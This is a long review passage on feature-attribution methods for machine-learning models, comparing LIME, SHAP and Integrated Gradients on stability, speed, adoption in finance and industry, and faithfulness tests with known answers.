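LIME's explanations vary between runs partly because of how it shortens its list of features. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a noiseless score, $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, where the features are independent. Ordinary least squares recovers these coefficients exactly from as few as four perturbed copies of the input. The Lasso instead adds features one at a time, choosing whichever is most correlated with the part of the score still unexplained. When it chooses between $x_2$ and $x_3$, that part still includes much of $x_1$'s effect, which acts as noise. With 1,000 copies, the noise is about as large as the gap between 0.75 and 0.7, and $x_3$ came in ahead of $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. The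 LIME package's default method for short explanations also adds features one at a time, so it too has to choose between features with similar effects.

The other setting is the kernel width, because a narrow kernel leaves only a few copies with much weight. Statisticians estimate the effective number of copies from the weights $w_i$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

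Suppose a table has 20 features, each in four bins, and LIME draws 5,000 copies. The weighting formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give for the default software then implies these effective numbers:

| Kernel width | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|
| 3.87 (their default) | about 4,980 |
| 1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.7 | about 34 |

At a width of 0.7, LIME estimates 21 coefficients from the equivalent of 34 copies. At the default width, it uses almost all the copies, but only because it gives nearly every one the same weight. Garreau and von Luxburg say that the width is then redundant. They nevertheless recommend wide kernels for tabular data, which makes the explanations steadier but much less local.

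*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores, each from 0 to 100, that let a user detect instability before trusting an explanation. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, so two lists of seven features with six in common score 86. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap between runs.

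The researchers tested the indices on a boosted-tree model of loan defaults, built from 56,311 records pooled from several Italian lenders. They first cut the data to 20 features, because LIME gave nearly all the features almost equal coefficients when the model used 100. Over 10 runs with seven features per explanation, LIME explained one good payer consistently when the kernel width and ridge penalty were suitable. The main reasons it gave were the applicant's credit-bureau score and the absence of missed instalments, which makes financial sense. When those settings were poorly chosen, the explanation changed on each run. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

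The CSI can be high even when coefficients vary a great deal between runs. If two runs estimate the same coefficient with the same amount of noise, their 95% intervals overlap about 99% of the time, however wide the intervals are.

### Answers that depend on the settings

More copies reduce the noise, but the coefficients LIME converges to can still depend on an arbitrary setting. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, for a linear model and LIME's default weights, a feature's coefficient is the model's own weight multiplied by the average difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the means of the other bins.

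The lender's model lowers risk by half a point for every thousand of income. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 20,000 and 60,000, and an applicant earns 43,000. With four bins, the applicant's bin has a mean of 45,000, and the others have means of 25,000, 35,000 and 55,000. Subtracting these from 45,000 gives 20, 10 and $-10$ thousand, which average 6.67, so LIME gives income $-0.5 \times 6.67 = -3.3$. With five bins, the applicant falls in the middle one, the differences cancel, and LIME gives income 0, as it would a feature the model ignores. SHAP gives income $-1.5$ for this applicant, and 0 only for someone who earns exactly the average. In Garreau and von Luxburg's own test, changing from four bins to five brought all ten of LIME's coefficients for a linear model close to zero.

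Kernel width can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero, though not in every version of LIME. *Explaining the Explainer* analysed a simplified version that weights copies by their exact distance from the input. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, it gave the two features coefficients of about 11.4 and $-4.1$ at a width of 1, although their effects are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that this can't happen in the default software when the model is linear, because the width doesn't affect the size of the coefficients LIME gives it. Width still matters for non-linear models. When they applied LIME to a kernel regression on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the width.

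LIME's explanations can also change sharply when the input changes only slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input, within a small neighbourhood. LIME and SHAP both did poorly on this measure. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that LIME's bins could be part of the reason. In the lending example with four bins, an applicant on 39,900 gets $+3.3$ for income and one on 40,100 gets $-3.3$, because the bin boundary is at 40,000. SHAP gives them $+0.05$ and $-0.05$. But a large change in an explanation isn't always a fault, because if the model's score jumps at 40,000, a good explanation should change there too.

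One artefact that Garreau and von Luxburg found on decision trees is that LIME can give a feature credit where the score is completely flat. Suppose a tree gives a risk of 100 to applicants in the lowest quarter for income and the highest quarter for debt, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant in the lowest quarter for both features gets a score of 0, and small changes in either feature don't alter it. With a very wide kernel, LIME still gives income $+25$, because other applicants with low incomes can score 100, and gives debt $-8.3$. SHAP is open to the same complaint, since it gives income $+9.4$ and debt $-15.6$ if every combination of quarters is equally common. But SHAP is meant to explain the gap between this applicant's score and the average, whereas LIME is supposed to describe the model near the applicant.

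### Measured against SHAP

Lundberg and Lee made the first direct comparison when they introduced SHAP. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each sample size, they estimated one feature's attribution 200 times and plotted the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Kernel SHAP approached the true Shapley value with fewer model runs than an older sampling method. LIME's estimates could settle on a substantially different value. This shows that LIME computes a different quantity, which is a defect only if one already wants Shapley values.

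*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the noise directly. For the same input, LIME's attributions typically varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. When the study replaced exact numbers with coarser ones, however, SHAP's attributions moved 3.0 to 14.1 times as much as LIME's, after normalisation. Part of this gap follows from completeness, which requires SHAP to distribute any shift in the model's output among the features, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. Rerunning LIME on unchanged data with a new random seed disturbed its ranking of features more than coarsening the data with the same seed.

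Other 2026 results are also unfavorable to LIME, with exceptions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME on random forests and support-vector machines, but notes that no method can be expected to win on every dataset and model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of explanations for four kinds of tree-based model, and LIME scored lower than SHAP in every comparison. LIME did best on random forests, scoring 0.79 on a German credit dataset, compared with 0.64 to 0.71 on three kinds of boosted trees.

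*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used the VSI on models that predict the outcome of a business process from the events so far. LIME became less stable as the event sequences grew longer. The correlation between length and stability was $-0.66$ for a neural network but only $-0.16$ for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. On XGBoost, LIME was slightly more stable than the paper's new method.

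Part of SHAP's advantage on tree-based models is simply that TreeSHAP doesn't sample, so any sampling method will look noisy beside it.

TreeSHAP is also faster than LIME. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) timed both on XGBoost models with randomly generated data. It first varied the number of rows, using five features, and then varied the number of features, using 1,000 rows. LIME took considerably longer, and the gap widened as either number grew. By default, LIME runs the model on 5,000 altered copies of each row, so explaining 1,000 rows takes five million model runs.

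The researchers needed attributions for whole datasets because they were testing for unequal treatment. Their method trains a second model to guess each person's protected group from the attributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently, even if it approves them at equal rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2023 paper, gives the example of a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so the effects cancel out in its predictions.

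Kernel SHAP does not share this speed. By default, the SHAP package draws $2M + 2{,}048$ sets of features for a model with $M$ features, and it runs the model on each set once per background row. With 20 features and 100 background rows, each explanation takes 208,800 model runs, about 42 times LIME's 5,000. With a single background row, it takes 2,088, fewer than LIME. Musco and Witter's tests showed that Kernel SHAP is noisy too. Someone explaining a support-vector machine is therefore choosing between two sampling methods, and LIME may well take less computation.

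### Repairs and what they cost

Researchers began publishing repairs within a few years of LIME's release. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed, decides how many copies to draw by testing each choice of feature:

1. Draw an initial set of copies and find the two features most correlated with the unexplained part of the score.
2. Estimate the probability $p$ that their order would reverse with a fresh set of copies.
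3. If $p$ is below a chosen limit $\alpha$, accept the leader and move on to the next feature.
4. Otherwise, increase the number of copies from $n$ to $n' = n\,(Z_\alpha / Z_p)^2$ and start again. $Z_\alpha$ and $Z_p$ are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ and $p$.

For example, if 1,000 copies leave a 20% chance of reversal and the limit is 5%, S-LIME needs $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.842)^2$, or about 3,800 copies. If two features had equal effects, S-LIME would run forever, so the user sets a maximum number of copies.

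On the sepsis network, with a maximum of 100,000 copies, S-LIME raised the average overlap for the top five features from 0.34 to 0.99. On the tumour forest, with a maximum of 10,000, the overlap rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. Zhou and colleagues gave ordinary LIME 1,000 copies in every comparison, so their results don't separate the benefit of S-LIME's test from the benefit of running the model up to 100 times as often.

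Other repairs change different parts of the procedure:

- **OptiLIME** (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) searches for a kernel width that balances stability against a close fit to the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that it doesn't make LIME any more stable at a given width, and the search itself takes repeated runs.
- **DLIME** (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces the random copies with real training cases from a cluster near the input, so every run gives the same answer. It needs access to the training data, and the fit can be poor where there are few nearby cases.
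- **BayLIME** (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the copies with prior beliefs about the coefficients, which makes the results steadier and less sensitive to the kernel. The user has to supply those beliefs, and strong ones can outweigh the evidence from the model.
- **GLIME** (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) draws copies near the input more often, instead of drawing them evenly and then giving most of them tiny weights. This makes a narrow kernel affordable, but the user still has to decide what counts as near.
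- **Green LIME** (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose informative copies, so that it needs fewer model runs. Its inventors developed it for tables and regression models.

Suppose an image has 100 patches, and LIME multiplies a copy's weight by 0.1 for each patch switched off. A typical random copy has 50 patches off and a weight of $10^{-50}$, so it contributes almost nothing to the fit. GLIME instead switches off each patch with probability $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, and gives all copies equal weight. This keeps the regression's target the same while letting every copy contribute to the fit.

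There is little sign that these repairs replaced the original LIME. In 2023, *Beyond Demographic Parity* timed a LIME release from 2020, which predates most of the repairs. The four 2026 stability studies also tested the original, although researchers would probably use it as a reference point even if practitioners had moved on. A user can get the benefit without new software by raising the number of copies until the answer stops changing.

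### Repeating the same wrong answer

Setting the random seed is an even easier fix, and it makes every run identical. This hides the noise without reducing it, because the repeated explanation is still one arbitrary draw among many.

Attributions can be free of noise and still be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model depends on. For the applicant with an income of 43,000, LIME with five bins gives income an attribution that approaches 0 as the number of copies grows. With enough copies, LIME would score almost perfectly on any repeatability test while giving almost no credit to a feature that the model uses. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that explanations can score well on their indices by agreeing with each other, without matching what the model does. SHAP's better repeatability doesn't prove that it is faithful either, and people can deliberately build models that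 mislead both methods.

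## Surveys, software and publications: how far LIME was displaced

Interviews, surveys and download counts put SHAP well ahead of LIME. They are better evidence of use than tests of stability and speed, which gave practitioners reasons to prefer SHAP, at least for tree-based models. It is less clear whether SHAP displaced LIME, that is, whether teams that used LIME by default stopped using it. None of these records follows the same teams over time, so SHAP's lead could also come from newer teams that never used LIME.

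### What organisations had deployed by 2020

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described what their organisations had deployed. Among the latter, feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The paper gives no counts, so how far Shapley values led LIME is unknown.

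Most of the people who read the explanations were engineers checking their own models. The paper lists eight selected uses, six of which were feature attribution. Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by the models' decisions, partly because the explanations often disagreed with experts' understanding of the subject.

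One company, which the paper calls Organisation A, helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Its clients' risk analysts review a model's Shapley values before deployment to check that it relies on the features a person would use. Loan officers and customer-support staff can also see the values, as percentages. If an applicant's attributions were $+5$ for income, $+2$ for missed payments and $-1$ for savings, their sizes would add up to 8, so income would appear as 62.5% of the decision.

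The paper's sample explanation is that "55% of the decision was decided by your age", and that age correlated positively with the outcome. The claim about correlation is a mistake, because it is based on the sign of the attribution, which does not show the direction of the feature's effect.

Organisation A compared Shapley values with LIME and found that LIME gave explanations that didn't match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues link this to research on LIME's sampling noise and its sensitivity to settings. But a counterintuitive explanation can also accurately describe a model that has learned something odd. A company that prefers whichever method agrees with its experts may therefore choose the less faithful one.

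For language models, the same company used Integrated Gradients to show content moderators which words had led a model to flag a review as malicious. So by 2020 at least one company was choosing its explanation method based on the type of model.

The interviewees weren't a random sample. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, and about a third of that group's interviewees represented non-profits. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led the interviews with the first group. One of the researchers, Ankur Taly, worked there and had co-invented Integrated Gradients.

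Even so, Shapley values were already the most common choice among these organisations when the paper appeared in January 2020, less than three years after SHAP, so LIME was their default only briefly, if at all.

### The UK financial survey

Official surveys seldom cover particular attribution methods. One exception is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which the Bank of England carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms' conduct. It received 118 responses, including 50 from UK banks. Of the firms that responded, 75% were already using AI, and 81% of those used some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

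It isn't clear whether the last two figures are shares of all firms using AI or only of those using an explainability method. SHAP's 64% would be about 57 firms in the first case and about 46 in the second. "Feature importance" here means a general ranking of a model's features. Firms can produce one by averaging the sizes of SHAP values, so the two categories may overlap.

The Bank's discussion of the results gives no figure for LIME. If LIME was among the available answers, fewer firms chose it than SHAP, but the gap could be small or large. More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so they used at least one besides feature importance and SHAP. Some may well have used LIME to check the results of other methods.

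The Bank and the FCA have since run another survey, which closed on 31 July 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the results by the end of the year (*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). If they include a share for LIME, it would help settle how far LIME is behind SHAP in finance.

### Downloads and releases

Software records cover more users than either survey, though in less detail. The main Python packages are shap, lime and captum. Captum is a library for explaining neural networks and includes Integrated Gradients. Python users usually install packages from PyPI, the main public repository, or conda-forge, a community-run alternative.

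The weekly PyPI figures in the table come from DepScope, a package tracker. The shap figure is from April 2026, and the lime and captum figures are from a month later. The conda-forge totals come from Anaconda's pages for the three packages.

| | shap | lime | captum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI downloads in a week | 3,371,562 | 112,705 | 108,350 |
| conda-forge downloads, all time | 8.5 million | 313,000 | 147,500 |
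| Latest version | 0.51.0 | 0.2.0.1 | 0.9.0 |
| Date of that version | March 2026 | June 2020 | by May 2026 |

People and automated systems downloaded shap about 30 times as often as lime from PyPI, and about 27 times as often from conda-forge. ClickPy recorded 7.5 million PyPI downloads of shap in a month in spring 2025, and a PyPI leaderboard recorded 12.3 million in 30 days a year later. If the two trackers count the same way, shap's monthly downloads rose by nearly two-thirds.

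A fall in lime's downloads would be more direct evidence of displacement, but a single week's figure can't show whether downloads have fallen. At the weekly rate in the table, lime would still get nearly six million downloads a year.

The release histories differ just as much. CERN's PyPI mirror page, *shap 0.51.0* (2026), dates the latest version of shap to 4 March 2026. DepScope counted 38 contributors to the package in the previous year. The Python version of lime has had no release since June 2020. Its developers last updated the code in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, which also recorded 124 open issues. R Observatory's *lime* page lists ten releases of a separate R version since 2017, and its suggested citation for the current version is dated 2026.

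### What a download counts

Download counts don't measure how many people use a package, partly because software teams often have servers that install every required package from scratch whenever someone changes the code. A team that makes 100 changes a day could generate 700 downloads a week without anyone looking at an attribution. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* warns that its counts may include such automated installations and copies made by mirror sites. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard installer, but that count would still include automated installations made with pip.

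The download count for shap also includes installations triggered by other packages that depend on it. Existing users download a package again when a new version is released, which shap does often and lime hasn't done for six years. Some of the 30-to-1 ratio may therefore reflect maintenance and automation rather than people's choices, though these effects would have to be enormous to reverse it.

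A package's download total also doesn't show which method people ran. Captum offers several methods besides Integrated Gradients. The shap package includes Expected Gradients as well as TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, so some of its users may be using a gradient method.

On GitHub, where developers share code, users can star projects they like, which provides a different measure. Shap had about 25,000 stars in 2026 and lime about 11,900 in 2025, a ratio of only about 2 to 1. Stars accumulate over the years and few people remove them, so the counts reflect past interest as well as present use. The difference between the two ratios could be explained by displacement, with many people having noticed LIME but few still installing it, or by automated installation of shap.

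### Possible reasons for SHAP's lead

Only two of these sources record why someone chose between SHAP and LIME, and the choices differed. Organisation A preferred Shapley values because LIME's explanations seemed wrong. The developer of PyPI's *lime audit*, a small package that tests explanations of text classifiers, rejected SHAP because it was slower for transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and computationally demanding to run on a free server without a graphics processor. The package uses LIME with 300 altered copies of each text. Organisation A worked mostly with tables, so both choices fit the idea that SHAP's advantage depends on the model.

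**Speed on trees** is the best-supported general explanation for why SHAP displaced LIME. TreeSHAP's speed and lack of sampling noise are well established, and it suits the models that financial firms use most. The Bank of England found that boosted trees made up 32% of firms' AI uses, while transformers came second at 10%. Random forests and decision trees were among the next most common. But the Bank didn't report which explanation methods firms used with which models, so the link between SHAP's use and tree models is an inference.

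There is some direct evidence that completeness mattered. Bhatt and colleagues recorded it as the criterion for comparing explanations in the three uses where loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators read them. A company that applies this criterion strictly will reject LIME whenever its fitted line doesn't match the model's prediction. But the criterion is easy to meet, since even a method that assigned the whole change in the score to one random feature would satisfy it. Completeness also can't explain why a company would prefer SHAP to Integrated Gradients, since both are complete.

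SHAP's global plots show a whole dataset at once, which data scientists find useful for debugging. The interviews suggest demand for this. Organisation A planned to average Shapley values over groups such as refused applicants. Another company used heatmaps to check a model that detects drivers' smiles, but could find no useful way to combine them across 100 million video frames. However, no interviewee reported deploying a global explanation, although Shapley values were already the most common kind of attribution. Global plots may have helped SHAP spread later, or engineers may have used them informally, but the interviews don't provide evidence that the plots caused its early lead.

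Convenient software probably helped SHAP too. The shap package's introductory page shows how to explain a boosted-tree model's prediction with two lines of code and plot the result with a third. The same commands work with several tree libraries and with transformers. Lime's lack of new releases is a less convincing explanation for SHAP's early lead, because Bhatt and colleagues published their findings five months before lime's last release. The lack of releases may have widened the gap since, but the gap could also have contributed to the lack of releases, because popular packages attract more contributors.

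**Platform defaults** favour SHAP over LIME in at least one commercial product. DataRobot, a platform for building and running models, has two built-in ways to explain predictions, SHAP and its own method, XEMP. DataRobot's *LIME explanations for models* presents LIME as an addition that users run through separate code. Because people tend to use built-in tools, this could lead many new users to SHAP, but whether it did is unknown without usage figures. DataRobot may have built SHAP in because its customers were already asking for it.

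**Regulators' familiarity** with SHAP is the most speculative explanation. Data scientists at financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that every model had to pass an internal audit before use, and they saw explanations as a way to show that a model was sound. It would make sense for them to choose a method that auditors already knew. The Bank of England's survey names SHAP and describes how it works, so at least one regulator is familiar with it. But that survey came almost five years after the interviews and may only reflect what firms were already using. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) includes a contribution on explainability from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but supervisors could be interested in explainability whichever method firms preferred.

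### Where LIME and Integrated Gradients remain

LIME has kept a larger place in research than its downloads suggest. Researchers still publish new variants and compare other methods with the original. But publication counts are a poor guide to practice, because they include papers that use LIME only as a comparison, even those that conclude nobody should use it.

Integrated Gradients hasn't replaced LIME as a general-purpose method. Captum's weekly downloads are slightly below lime's, and only some of captum's users run Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients also can't explain boosted trees, which make up nearly a third of UK financial firms' AI uses. Where it appears in the interviews, the model is a neural network for text. Another company in the interviews also worked with text but used plain gradients instead. It found the words in a forum post that most affected a sentiment model,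 then changed as few of them as possible to reverse the model's answer.

Gradient methods also require access to a model's internals, which firms may not have when they buy a model from a supplier. The Bank of England found that outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses in UK finance, up from 17% in 2022. A firm that can only query a supplier's model can't use Integrated Gradients or TreeSHAP, but it can still use LIME or Kernel SHAP. Researchers have also adapted LIME's regression to language model prompts.

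## Tests in which the right answer is known

SHAP's popularity and repeatability don't show that its attributions are faithful. The true attributions for an ordinary model are unknown, so nobody can check SHAP's directly. Comparing methods doesn't establish whether they are faithful either, because they often disagree.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether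 a bankruptcy counted towards it or against it.

The researchers then ran LIME, Kernel SHAP, IG and three simpler gradient methods on four datasets, with enough samples or steps for the attributions to stabilize. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, perhaps because both fit a regression to copies of the image with patches removed. But the pixel rankings from IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001.

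Some of this disagreement arises even when both methods are correct. In the two-symptom model, the plain gradient and IG give fever opposite signs because the gradient describes a small change, while IG describes the whole difference from a healthy person.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input, a simple gradient method, 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). The paper's finding that 86% used arbitrary rules or had no way to resolve disagreements is based on only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method,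 and two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

### Three meanings of "right"

Testers can avoid the problem by constructing data or models for which they know the answer. But the known answer may be whether the model uses a feature, whether the feature is related to the outcome, or whether changing the feature would change the outcome.

Suppose a model works out how much flour is in a bowl by subtracting the bowl's weight from the total on the scale. Flour averages 500 grams, bowls average 300 grams, and the two weights are unrelated. A 400-gram bowl holding 600 grams of flour gives a total of 1,000 grams. SHAP's formula for linear models, applied with marginal removal, assigns $+200$ to the total and $-100$ to the bowl's weight. These add up to 100, the number of grams of flour above the average.

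| | Total weight | Bowl's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | yes | yes |
| Is it related to the amount of flour? | yes | no |
| Would changing it change the amount of flour? | not if someone only swaps the bowl | no |

The bowl's weight is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the outcome that helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this problem by Haufe and colleagues (2014) and later by Wilming and colleagues. An optimal model has to use suppressors when they are available, and popular attribution methods systematically give them credit. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard the bowl's $-100$ is an error, though it is correct for someone who wants to know what the model depends on.

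Researchers often confuse these questions in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, 91% of which used SHAP. In 42% of the papers, the researchers clearly presented attributions as relationships in the data, and the wording in another 15% was ambiguous. Some researchers also recommended that managers or policymakers act on the features with the highest SHAP values, which assumes that changing those features would change the outcome.

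Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants, using a known linear rule for approval, and trained a neural network that predicted 86% of the decisions correctly. The rule slightly favoured married applicants, but SHAP gave one married applicant a negative attribution for being married. The network may have learned this weak effect wrongly. If so, SHAP could have described the network accurately and still misled a reader about the approval rule.

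Across 100 applicants, LIME matched the rule's signs, order and top features better than SHAP did, partly because the two methods measure different things. The researchers had turned off LIME's bins, so its coefficients estimated slopes, and the rule's weights are slopes too. SHAP values also depend on how far each applicant is from average. Dividing by that distance improved SHAP's results but did not fully correct them.

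### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a test that doesn't require knowing the true attribution. They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the attribution maps changed. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular gradient method, barely changed, while those from the plain gradient did change. IG's maps still showed the outlines of objects after randomization.

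IG multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, bright objects can stand out in the map even when the slopes are random. Sundararajan and Taly, two of IG's inventors, responded to an early version of the results by arguing that IG appeared to fail because the analysis ignored the signs of the attributions and counted pixels that get zero for matching the baseline. Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

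### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut in a dataset gives testers a feature they know the model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings and colleagues planted words that gave away the label in text datasets and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. Some popular configurations of these methods did badly even on simple shortcuts. A basic method that uses only the size of the gradient worked well on BERT, an early transformer. Yilun Zhou and colleagues (2022) modified datasets in a similar way and also found flaws in common attribution methods.

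A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, using images, found that explanations were ineffective at revealing shortcuts when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a cue in models that did not rely on it.

Clark and colleagues investigated such false alarms with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on three versions of the data:

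- In the **confounded** version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
- In the **balanced** version, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label.
- In the **no-watermark** version, none of the images had it.

The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

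The researchers then computed attributions for each network's predictions on the same test images, with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever data the network was trained on.

For the confounded and balanced networks, the table shows how much of the variation in this ratio came from whether the watermark was in the test image, and how much came from whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Gradient SHAP is related to Expected Gradients. Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are older methods that work backwards through the network.

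| Method | Watermark present in the image | Watermark was a shortcut in training |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| LRP, two versions | 70% and 67% | 3% and 3% |
| Edge detector (ignores the network) | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values (ignore the network) | 51% | 0% |

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it was a shortcut, and the difference was statistically significant over thousands of images. But it was far too small to notice in a single map.

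The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. It did affect their predictions, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones. Balanced networks may also use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. High attribution could therefore be faithful in all three cases, but it would still be a poor way to find shortcuts, because a user couldn't tell a harmful shortcut from a harmless correction.

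Clark and colleagues found stronger evidence of a fault when they reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were just as accurate, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, in all three kinds of network. IG did the same in the confounded and balanced networks. This is unsurprising if the baseline is all zeros, a common default, because zero now means white, which is close to the bright watermark.

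A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, half the animal photographs were darkened and half the vehicle photographs brightened. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on balanced ones. IG, Gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP gave brightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the training data. Only deconvolution responded to both darkening and brightening when brightness was a shortcut, and to neither when it wasn't.

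These results show that visual prominence and the way inputs are coded as numbers can affect attributions more than what a network learned, at least for the one type of network tested and the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues ignored the attributions' signs, a choice Sundararajan and Taly had criticised in the randomisation test, so signed maps might have separated the networks better. They didn't test LIME, so their results don't show whether it would have done better.

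### Tables with known formulas

Testers have more control over tables, because they can generate every column. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used three tables with 5,000 rows and 20 features, only five or six of which affected the outcome. In one table, the score for each of three classes was a weighted sum of five features. Another used curves and products, and the last used mostly products, with scores such as $x_0x_1 + x_2$. Katakam trained a neural network on each table and compared the network's attributions with values calculated from the table's formula.

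| | Linear | Curves and products | Mostly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the formula: SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Rank correlation: IG | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation: LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Share of attribution on noise: SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Share on noise: IG | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Share on noise: LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

Of the three methods, LIME ranked the features best on the linear table and worst on the two non-linear ones. On the non-linear tables, it put only a little less attribution on noise than it would have by spreading attribution evenly over all 20 features. An even spread would put 75% on noise in the first two tables and 70% in the third. SHAP beat IG on all three tables, but took about 33 seconds for each test set, compared with 15 for LIME and 2 for IG.

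However, the formula describes the data, not the network. Katakam added random noise to the labels, and on the two non-linear tables the networks still learned every training label. They must have memorised some of the noise, perhaps by using the irrelevant features, so some attribution to those features could be faithful. Katakam also defined the right attribution as the slope times the distance from the average. IG and SHAP measure larger changes, so they can differ from it without being wrong. The same definition favours Katakam's own method, which multiplies a filtered gradient by that distance and had the best rank correlation on all three tables.

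### Deleting features

On real data, testers often delete the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can do this without knowing the correct attribution, but they must decide what to do with the model after deleting the features.

One option is to retrain the model after removing the features that a method ranks highest. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Katakam applied it to data on incomes and credit-card defaults, replacing the top features with their averages and training a new network each time. A lower average accuracy means that the method had found features that were more important.

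| | Incomes | Credit-card defaults |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |

The figures are areas under the accuracy curve up to 50% removal, so the highest possible value is 0.5. The differences are tiny, and the order changes between datasets. Removing the first few features from the income data slightly raised accuracy for IG and SHAP, probably because the new networks switched to correlated features. The lender with two identical income columns would have the same problem. Deleting the column its model used would not lower accuracy after retraining, because the new model could use the copy, so a perfectly faithful attribution would look wrong.

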